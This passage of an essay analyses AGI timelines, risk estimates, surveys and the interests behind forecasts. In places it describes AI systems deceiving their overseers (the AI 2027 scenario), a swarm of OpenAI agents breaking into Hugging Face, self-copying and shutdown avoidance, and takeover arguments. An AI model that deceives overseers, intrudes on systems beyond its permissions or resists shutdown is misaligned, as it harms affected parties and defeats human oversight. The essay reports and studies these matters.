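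The omission matters a lot in the 50% case. A 30-year wait lowers the average for people alive today from 700 years to 668, but it raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 98%. Bostrom's model also treats an 18.6% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 18.6% of people. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would see a difference, because in the second case the survivors could still have descendants.

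A variation on the model shows how much this could change the best launch date. Suppose that each year something other than AI has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, an illustrative figure, and that a successful launch would remove that danger. A person who cared only about humanity's survival would then wait about 38 years, until the risk of launching had fallen below 1%.

Binder (2021) found a similar conflict in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He calculated that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

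*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, is an angry reply to Bostrom. Haggstrom writes that he cares about future generations, a preference that falls outside Bostrom's analysis. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but it is a fair challenge to a model in which people mainly want more years of good life. Finally, he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, a question Bostrom doesn't discuss.

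Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom considers this a way of avoiding responsibility, and fears that policymakers will take the paper as a guide. Readers do seem to treat it as advice. Clark (2026), for example, titled his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

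### Who needs AGI to come early

Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early date, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who is 75 in 2028 would be 105 in 2058. If she hopes that powerful AI will cure her, that hope depends on early arrival, since a 30-year delay would almost certainly end it. A 25-year-old would be 55 and could still benefit from most of what Amodei describes, though a later date would mean a longer wait and a lower chance of living to see it.

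Amodei and Altman don't need AGI to come early to believe that AI will be good for humanity in the long run, but their case for the next 20 years depends much more on the date. In the formula V = T + p × G, a 30-year delay makes p zero for any period that ends before 2058, which leaves only T, the value of AI short of AGI. Altman offers a little evidence about T, such as scientists who say that AI has already made them two or three times as productive. Amodei's essay is almost entirely about G, so a reader with no other reason to be hopeful about AI's effects by 2045 would need AGI to arrive soon.

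## Does expecting AGI soon make people more worried?

Amodei's and Altman's hopes for the next 20 years depend on AGI arriving in time to help. People who worry about AI may think the same early date leaves too little time to prepare. If AGI arrives in 2030, researchers have about four years to work out how to make it safe, governments to pass laws, and workers to find something else to do, compared with 24 years if it arrives in 2050.

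### What extra time is worth

How much those 20 years matter depends on how well people would use them. As in Bostrom's calculation, suppose that each year of preparation removes a fixed share, d, of the remaining risk. If r₀ is the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe if it arrived today, the risk in t years is

r(t) = r₀ × (1 − d)ᵗ

This table shows a risk that starts at 50% in 2026.

| Risk removed each year (d) | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2050 |
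|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 4% |
| 1% | 48% | 39% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

If d is 10%, AGI is about eight times as dangerous in 2030 as in 2050. The date makes no difference if d is zero, and it matters little to someone who thinks r₀ is tiny. An early date should therefore frighten people mainly if they think that AGI is dangerous and that more time would make it safer.

The speed of progress once AGI is close may matter as much as the date. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which the loop that Amodei described at Davos runs fast enough to fit years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that companies could run enough copies of a capable AI to add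 the equivalent of millions more.

The group expected this speed to bring cures and other benefits forward by years. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they also listed three dangers: society might not adapt in time, people might lose control of AI, and checks on power might weaken. An intelligence explosion in 2050 could be just as fast as one in 2028. Governments would have longer to plan for it but would still have only months to act once it began.

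*AI 2027* is a story about those months. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming in early 2027. By September, its newest system is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company's safety researchers find evidence that the system has been deceiving them, but a Chinese rival is close behind, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the system.

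The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and in 2030 the company's AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company shuts the system down and builds replacements whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people hold enormous power. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates several times, but both endings start from the same early date and differ in whether the company slows down at the end.

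The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants more time. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he predicted very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He must think d in the formula is well above zero, since otherwise a pause would only postpone the danger.

### Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind

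Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has changed his views on both how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, says Bengio became worried after ChatGPT came out because he could no longer tell himself that serious risks were far in the future. Bengio has said he felt "desperate" at that time and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. At least as he remembers it, expecting the risks sooner made him more worried.

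His next change of mind had a different cause. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin", as he told Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, because he had become confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He hadn't started to expect powerful AI later, and he said in the same interview that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially.

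Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is working on a design he calls Scientist AI. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and to produce answers that people reward. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and would have no aims of its own. A company could use it to estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio now thinks the predictor could also become a safe agent.

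In April he told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, because he saw a way to prevent loss of control. That belief had made him less worried about losing control while AI was advancing quickly. Timing still matters to him because the fix has to be ready before AI becomes too powerful. Critics of Scientist AI, his proposed fix, think it may come too late to help.

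In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control. About a week later, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that "society needs time" to put safeguards in place (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). These warnings are consistent with his optimism in January, because he thinks a safe method exists but the leading companies aren't using it.

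Bengio expects superintelligence in as little as five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* But some of his worry doesn't depend on AGI. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he says that if AI stays much better at some tasks than others, there may never be an "AGI moment", and AI could already have dangerous capabilities.

### An argument without a date

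In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies grow AI by training it. They don't design its goals piece by piece, and they don't understand the result well enough to read its goals off.
2. Training produces drives that match the trainers' intentions only loosely. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no calories.
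3. A superintelligence with such drives would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy, and no reason to leave enough for people.
4. People couldn't defeat it, and they couldn't learn from the first failure because nobody would survive it.

None of these steps includes a date. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which is easy even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They think the year someone builds superintelligence is hard to predict.

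In the formula, they put r₀ close to 100% and d close to zero. They think d could change, because their claim is about AI built with roughly today's methods and understanding, and decades of research could improve both. In the meantime, they want an international ban on developing superintelligence. In their view, an early date makes that ban more urgent but doesn't make superintelligence deadlier.

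Critics mostly dispute the steps about control. If weaker systems fail in ways that people survive, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, researchers can learn from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on an AI too weak to take over may fail on one strong enough to do so. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the method *will* fail, and it applies equally whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060.

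A high risk estimate is weak evidence of when someone expects AGI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Another researcher could give the same figure but not expect such AI until 2080.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, answered a survey about the timing and dangers of AGI. The organisers published results from the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

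The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 25% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Only 22% of respondents thought it was at least as likely as not by 2030. Even in this sample, the median date was about seven years away, slightly later than people usually mean by "soon".

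The median respondent also gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half fell between 14% and 50%.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no real link.

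Every respondent's 50% date was 2045 or earlier, so few of them could have given a low risk because they doubted that AGI would exist by 2100. This makes the result more informative, because in a broader sample that doubt alone would produce a link between expecting AGI later and giving a lower risk. Such doubt may partly explain why researchers in the UCL survey who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Among the safety leaders, any link has to come mostly from something else, such as the time left to prepare.

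The leaders' timelines were more clearly connected with what they wanted to do. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Of all 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort to stop *people* from using AI to seize power.

The researchers in ESPAI gave a later date than the safety leaders (2047) and a lower median chance of an extremely bad outcome (5%). But the organisers chose the safety leaders from people who were already working on existential risk, and that alone could produce the difference.

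In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, half expect AGI early. In each half, 100 people are very worried about it, so timelines and worry are unrelated. Of the worried people who expect AGI early, 50 go into AI safety. Only 10 of those who expect it late do, because the rest think the problem can wait. All 60 people in the safety field are worried, and 83% expect AGI early, compared with 50% of the original group. Someone who compared the field with other researchers could easily conclude that expecting AGI early makes people worry.

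Worry can also lead people to expect AGI sooner. A person who already fears AI may join a community where most people expect AGI early, read the same essays and adopt its members' timelines. The weak correlation within the group is also hard to interpret. If people who expect AGI late join only when they are unusually worried, the link between early timelines and worry would look weaker in the survey than it is among researchers in general.

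### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Studying both worried and calm people is a better way to find out what separates them. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts.

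Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met members of the other group on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants in both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
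|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI developed by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI developed by 2100 but not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
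| At least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that it would arrive this century. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimated chance of powerful AI gives a rough estimate of the risk if powerful AI arrives, which is 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive this century therefore explains almost none of the gap.

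The groups may still have disagreed about the date. Both could have given powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 even if one expected it in 2035 and the other in 2080.

They disagreed about how long people would remain in charge afterwards. The sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies or governments might hold powerful AI back. This explains how they could expect powerful AI by 2100 and still give 2450 as the year AI would replace people as the main force in the world. Three of the 11 answered "never". The other group's answer was 2045. The 405-year gap is formally a difference in timelines, but expecting AI to displace people by 2045 already involves a view about whether people can control it.

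The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* contrasts this with the sceptics' starting point, that the world usually changes slowly. Neither the comparison with other species nor Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on when AGI arrives.

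Some participants linked their forecasts directly to timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how they would judge the risk if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One concerned participant started from a 35% risk and added ten percentage points "for shorter timelines". Another was unsure whether to raise or lower the estimate, because the discovery would also make a good policy response more likely. A sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question covered the next few centuries, so his calm depended partly on expecting the danger to come late.

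A solution to the control problem would have a much bigger effect. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 that a theoretical solution should work, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast.

Fast progress doesn't always increase worry, either. During the study, which took place just after the release of GPT-4, six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Ten participants thought very fast economic growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four expected no overall effect. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to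 control powerful AI.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common any of these views is. But it fits Bengio's case and Field's finding that people who see AI as a controllable tool worry less than those who see it as an agent. Expecting AGI soon seems to add to people's worry if they already doubt that anyone could control it, but to add much less if they trust the controls. Nobody has yet measured this effect among researchers who weren't chosen for their views on risk.

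### Worry without expecting AGI

Some of AI's harshest critics don't expect AGI at all. In the formula V = T + p × G, they put p near zero and think T, the value of AI short of AGI, could easily be negative.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They describe language models as machines that produce synthetic text without understanding. They expect employers to use these machines mainly in ways that make work worse, by cutting staff and leaving the remaining workers to fix the machines' mistakes. They also object to the low pay of the people who label training data, and to governments that let unreliable software influence decisions about welfare or policing.

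An example from 2023 shows the kind of harm they mean. Soon after its helpline staff voted to unionise, the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would close the helpline, and it promoted a chatbot as an alternative. About two months later it took the chatbot offline because users reported that it gave them dieting advice.

Bender and Hanna's account of what language models can do is hard to reconcile with the proof that OpenAI's agents found for the Navier-Stokes problem. The proof does less to weaken their worries about work, because a capable system can still be unreliable and employers can use it to push down wages.

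Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has similar worries about work and power. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't automatically benefit most people. During much of the early Industrial Revolution, factory owners took most of the gains, and workers began to share in them only after gaining more political power.

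He also expects modest benefits from present AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that over ten years businesses would find it profitable to automate tasks that make up about 4.6% of the economy, and would save about 14.4% of the cost of those tasks. The resulting gain in productivity is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% over the whole decade. He based the savings on studies of early AI tools, so the figure is probably too low for the systems of 2026. But larger gains wouldn't remove his main worry, which is about who receives them.

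These critics think talk of imminent AGI is itself harmful. Bender and Hanna see both promises of paradise and warnings of extinction as advertising, because both make the product seem immensely powerful. Managers who believe it may dismiss people whose work the software can't do. Politicians may focus on hypothetical machines, with advice from the companies that hope to build them, and delay helping people whom today's systems have harmed.

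Acemoglu objects to the direction of AI research. He thinks AI could do far more good by giving workers such as electricians and nurses reliable information for their jobs. In his view, companies that aim for general, human-like systems neglect this use of AI and build tools that replace people.

### Preparing for both

The usual reply is that governments can prepare for AGI and deal with present harms at the same time. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, covers both. The report's latest edition describes deepfakes, manipulation and job losses alongside cyberattacks and new biological weapons, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that preparing for AGI involves much more than aligning AI.

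Some measures would help with both sides' concerns. Independent testers who can examine a company's models before release can look for both racial bias and signs of deception. A law that protects whistleblowers covers those who report a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as those who report agents that have escaped from a laboratory. Both sides also worry about concentrated power. Acemoglu worries that AI will enrich and strengthen a few companies, Bengio worries that it will help a small group build a dictatorship, and most of the safety leaders wanted more work on that danger too.

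In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their limited time or how funders divide their limited money.

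The reply also doesn't address Acemoglu's argument. Even if a government prepared carefully for AGI and punished every present abuse, AI companies could still put most of their money into systems designed to replace people. To change that, the government would have to influence what the companies build, for instance by taxing labour less relative to software and equipment, or by funding tools that help workers do more.

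## Do hopes and interests shape the dates people give?

The heads of AI companies tend to give early dates for AGI and speak hopefully about it, while most academics give later dates. Expecting AGI soon might make the company leaders hopeful. A person's job, income or wishes could also shape both the date and the attitude, so the two would go together even if neither caused the other.

### Who joins the companies

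Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks the gap between companies and universities may come from how people choose their careers. He suggests that people who are very optimistic about the power of present techniques are more likely to join a company investing heavily in them (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*).

Self-selection of this kind can produce a large gap. Suppose equally well-informed researchers give dates for AGI that form a bell curve around 2050, with about two-thirds falling between 2035 and 2065. If only those who expect AGI before 2040 apply to work for a company that is trying to build it, a quarter of the researchers will apply, and their median date will be 2033. That is 17 years earlier than the median for all the researchers, although nobody has changed their mind.

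Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about optimism about capabilities, but hopes for the outcome probably matter too. Someone who expects AGI soon and dreads it may prefer to work on safety or campaign against the companies. The companies could therefore end up with people who are hopeful and expect AGI soon, even if hope and timelines were unrelated among researchers in general.

In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts grouped public predictions made since 2000 according to the predictor's line of work. The median predicted date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. But these medians come from only 13, 16 and 6 predictions respectively.

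The gap is smaller in Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median date was 2040 for people from AGI conferences and 2050 for authors on a list of the 100 most cited in AI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that the AGI group was also the most enthusiastic about completing the survey, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list. The survey's overall median, 2040, therefore gave a lot of weight to the people with the earliest dates.

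People who work on AGI may also know more about it, so AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between groups as a rough upper limit on the effect of self-selection.

The evidence that industry and academia give different dates is weaker than Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation suggests. ESPAI found no sign of a difference in their dates for HLMI, though its "industry" group includes many people who work outside the leading AGI companies. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did recruit from companies that build frontier models. They asked participants to divide 100% probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

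Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely, including the AI experts, about half of whom worked at AI companies. Karger and colleagues also found that forecasts differed much less between groups than within them. Working at an AI company evidently doesn't mean accepting the dates its chief executive gives. But the study had only 27 industry participants, and its main results combine them with 25 policy researchers, so a moderate difference between company staff and everyone else could easily have gone unnoticed.

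Self-selection also affects whose forecasts people hear. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. A reader who collected the predictions would find only the five early ones.

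### What an early date is worth

Early dates can be worth a lot of money to AI companies. As Barfield points out, they help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and energy. An investor who discounts future profits by 10% a year values a profit in 2030 at about 6.7 times the same profit in 2050 (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). An early date may also help with hiring, since an engineer who wants to build AGI will probably prefer an employer that expects to succeed within a few years.

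Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments and "they have to pay off". He thought warnings could serve the same purpose as promises, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to run is also telling customers to depend on it. If he is right, commercial interest could link early dates with public fear as well as public hope.

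Researchers in firms don't necessarily believe their employers' marketing. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their greatest worry about AI, 7% of those in firms named hype, compared with 4% of those in universities. Researchers in firms were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This suggests that people in industry are less fearful than academics but no more willing to believe exaggerated claims, at least across companies in general.

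OpenAI once had a more direct financial interest in the word "AGI", because its contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once AGI existed. Willison (2026) traces the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a system that matched people at every kind of work would not count as AGI if it couldn't generate that much profit.

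Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI might decide too early. The companies have changed the terms twice since then.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights |
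| Since April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing |

Under the October 2025 terms (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. It also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion. AGI might therefore have cost Microsoft revenue payments but gained it far more as a shareholder.

Under the current terms, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

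The clause rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI early, not for predicting it early, though a credible prediction could have strengthened the company's position when it renegotiated. The clause can't explain Sam Altman's forecast that OpenAI would declare AGI by December 2026, or Greg Brockman's talk of "the AGI era", because it had been gone for months by then. Both men still had reason to impress investors and customers, however.

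### What insiders know

Company leaders could reply that they give early dates because they have information outsiders lack, such as how unreleased models perform and which experiments have worked. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew that their agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem before anyone outside the company could have considered it in their estimates.

That advantage is real but usually short, because companies tend to release comparable models within months. If secret results explained the gap in dates, outsiders' forecasts should move towards insiders' as the models come out. ESPAI's forecast did move earlier around the launch of ChatGPT, but LEAP's experts still gave late dates in the spring of 2026. Much of their disagreement with people like Daniel Kokotajlo is about what happens after AI can write all the code, so seeing next year's coding model would settle only part of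 it.

People can also understand AI models well without understanding the jobs those models might replace. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discuss Bill Gates's prediction that AI will replace doctors and teachers within a decade. Mitchell had questioned whether AI experts are the right people to make such predictions, and Narayanan strongly agreed. An engineer at OpenAI may be excellent at judging how the next model will do on a test but have a poor sense of what a teacher does all day.

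Many people without a product to sell also give early dates, including Yoshua Bengio, who runs a non-profit. Commercial interest might lead more people to give such dates, or to give them with more confidence, but people can arrive at them without it.

### Predicting AGI just in time

A person might also expect AGI soon because they want to live to see it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a strong version of this idea, that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the last years of their own lives. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70, and the two matched in every case. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named the supposed law after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau in 2007, but reported that nobody had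 kept her data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Their database had 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one year, taking the midpoint where someone had given a range. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could estimate the year the predictor would die, and they compared it with the predicted arrival of AI.

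Of the 55 predictions, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is close to chance, since about 17% would have done so if people had picked dates at random from the 60 years centred on their expected death.

AI Impacts checked the law in another way, using a later version of the database. If people expected AI to arrive at the end of their lives, a 70-year-old would expect it much sooner than a 30-year-old. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. In ESPAI's much larger sample, researchers with long careers also didn't give significantly different dates from newer ones.

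This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but not against others. AI Impacts notes that uploading might save a person from death directly, whereas human-level AI might not, so the law could hold for predictions about uploading but not for those about human-level AI. A 30-year-old researcher might also hope for AGI within ten years because it would make her work important, and a test based on life expectancy wouldn't detect that.

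Armstrong and Sotala found that people favored dates about 20 years away. Of the 95 timelines, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. They had misread a column recording how each prediction was justified as a record of who was an expert. Both accepted the correction, which doesn't affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside both AI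 and futurism.

Today's company leaders don't fit that pattern. Demis Hassabis will very likely still be working when his forecast of two to three years comes due, and Elon Musk has already missed a date. The typical researcher fits it better. ESPAI's 2023 survey gave 2047 and LEAP's 2026 survey gave 2050, both 24 years away. The fit may be a coincidence, since ESPAI's date in 2016 was 45 years away, but a late date can also be convenient for the person giving it.

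Wishful thinking also can't explain why some of the most worried people give early dates. Most of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 would presumably be relieved to learn that AGI was further away than they thought.

### How close people are to the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how much confidence people had in nuclear missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that the most confident people are managers and users who are committed to a technology but rely on the engineers' results. The engineers know the technology best, but they are fairly uncertain because they see the guesses and failed tests behind those results. Outsiders and opponents are also more uncertain than the managers and users. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident people in the middle form the trough.

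If this holds for AI, executives and investors would be surer about AGI than the researchers who train the models. O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the related idea that "distance lends enchantment", because researchers' views were more varied and complex than the public debate suggests.

Their evidence for this is thin. A group can have varied opinions without anyone in it being uncertain, for example if half are sure that AGI is inevitable and half are sure that it isn't. The survey also didn't compare researchers with executives or investors, who would be in the trough. It did allow a comparison with the public on whether companies should need permission to train on people's text and images. On that question, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public. This fits the outer side of the trough, where outsiders are unsure, but the question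 was about policy, not what AI can do.

A better test would use each person's own range of uncertainty, which Karger and colleagues collected for economic growth. They asked participants to assume rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast annual US growth in the late 2040s. Each participant gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

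| Group | Median best guess | Median low and high figures | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 7.0 points |
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 6.0 points |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 6.0 points |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% | 4.6 points |

The AI experts gave the widest range and the public the narrowest. This roughly fits the idea that people close to AI are less certain, but not the idea that uncertainty rises again among distant outsiders. It is also unclear which group is closest to the subject, since economists know more about growth and AI experts more about AI. Nobody seems to have compared ranges for AGI's date in this way.

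Individual cases don't settle the matter either. Sam Altman, an executive, gives confident dates, which fits MacKenzie's idea. But Hassabis and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also give early dates, and most of the Anthropic staff surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These people work close to the most advanced models and don't seem especially uncertain.

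### What sceptics and safety researchers have at stake

People who doubt that AGI is near have interests of their own. Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Richard Sutton each recommend an alternative to language models and work on it. If language models led to AGI by 2030, much of that work might look unnecessary. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are so closely associated with the idea of AI as a normal technology that they would be embarrassed if AI stopped fitting that description. Academics who can't afford frontier-scale computing also have a reason to hope that the next advance will come from a clever idea.

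For safety researchers, an early date makes their work more urgent and easier to fund. Many of them also have friends and colleagues who expect AGI soon, so they could lose standing by giving a much later date. Their funders have views too. Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on existential risk, paid for several of the main forecasting studies, including those by Grace and colleagues and by Karger and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues urge scepticism towards people with political or financial stakes in a technology, and they criticise ESPAI partly because an organisation focused on existential risk runs it. The same concern applies to their own survey, because they study responsible innovation and public participation and concluded that AI needs more public dialogue.

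Interests like these don't always determine the forecasts. Open Philanthropy funded a study in which the median forecast in every group was that US growth would stay near 2.5% a year until 2030, which gives little cause for alarm. During 2025, soon after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later, although they had a reputational reason to keep them.

LEAP's superforecasters are a reasonable approximation of people with no career in AI, and their median date for AGI was 2047, only three years before the experts'. If careers in AI strongly shifted people's dates in either direction, the difference would probably be larger, unless the shifts within the expert group cancelled out. But superforecasters may know less about AI. 80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts of five types of expert and concluded that every type has weaknesses and none seems especially reliable.

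### Why a motive doesn't make a forecast wrong

A motive affects how much a forecast should change a listener's mind. The listener can work this out by asking how likely the forecaster would be to say "AGI is near" if it were near, and how likely if it weren't:

odds after hearing the forecast = odds before × (chance of saying it if AGI is near ÷ chance of saying it if AGI isn't near)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, then hears someone say that it is. If the speaker is a chief executive who needs to raise money, and who would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it weren't, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 21%. If the speaker is an impartial expert who would say so 70% of the time if it were true and 20% if it weren't, the estimate should rise to about 47%. If the speaker is a well-known sceptic who would say so 30%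 of the time if it were true and only 3% if it weren't, it should rise to about 71%.

In this example, the chief executive's forecast is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make AGI any less likely. A listener who lowered the estimate below 20% because the executive had an interest in predicting AGI would be making a mistake, unless executives were more likely to predict AGI when it was far away.

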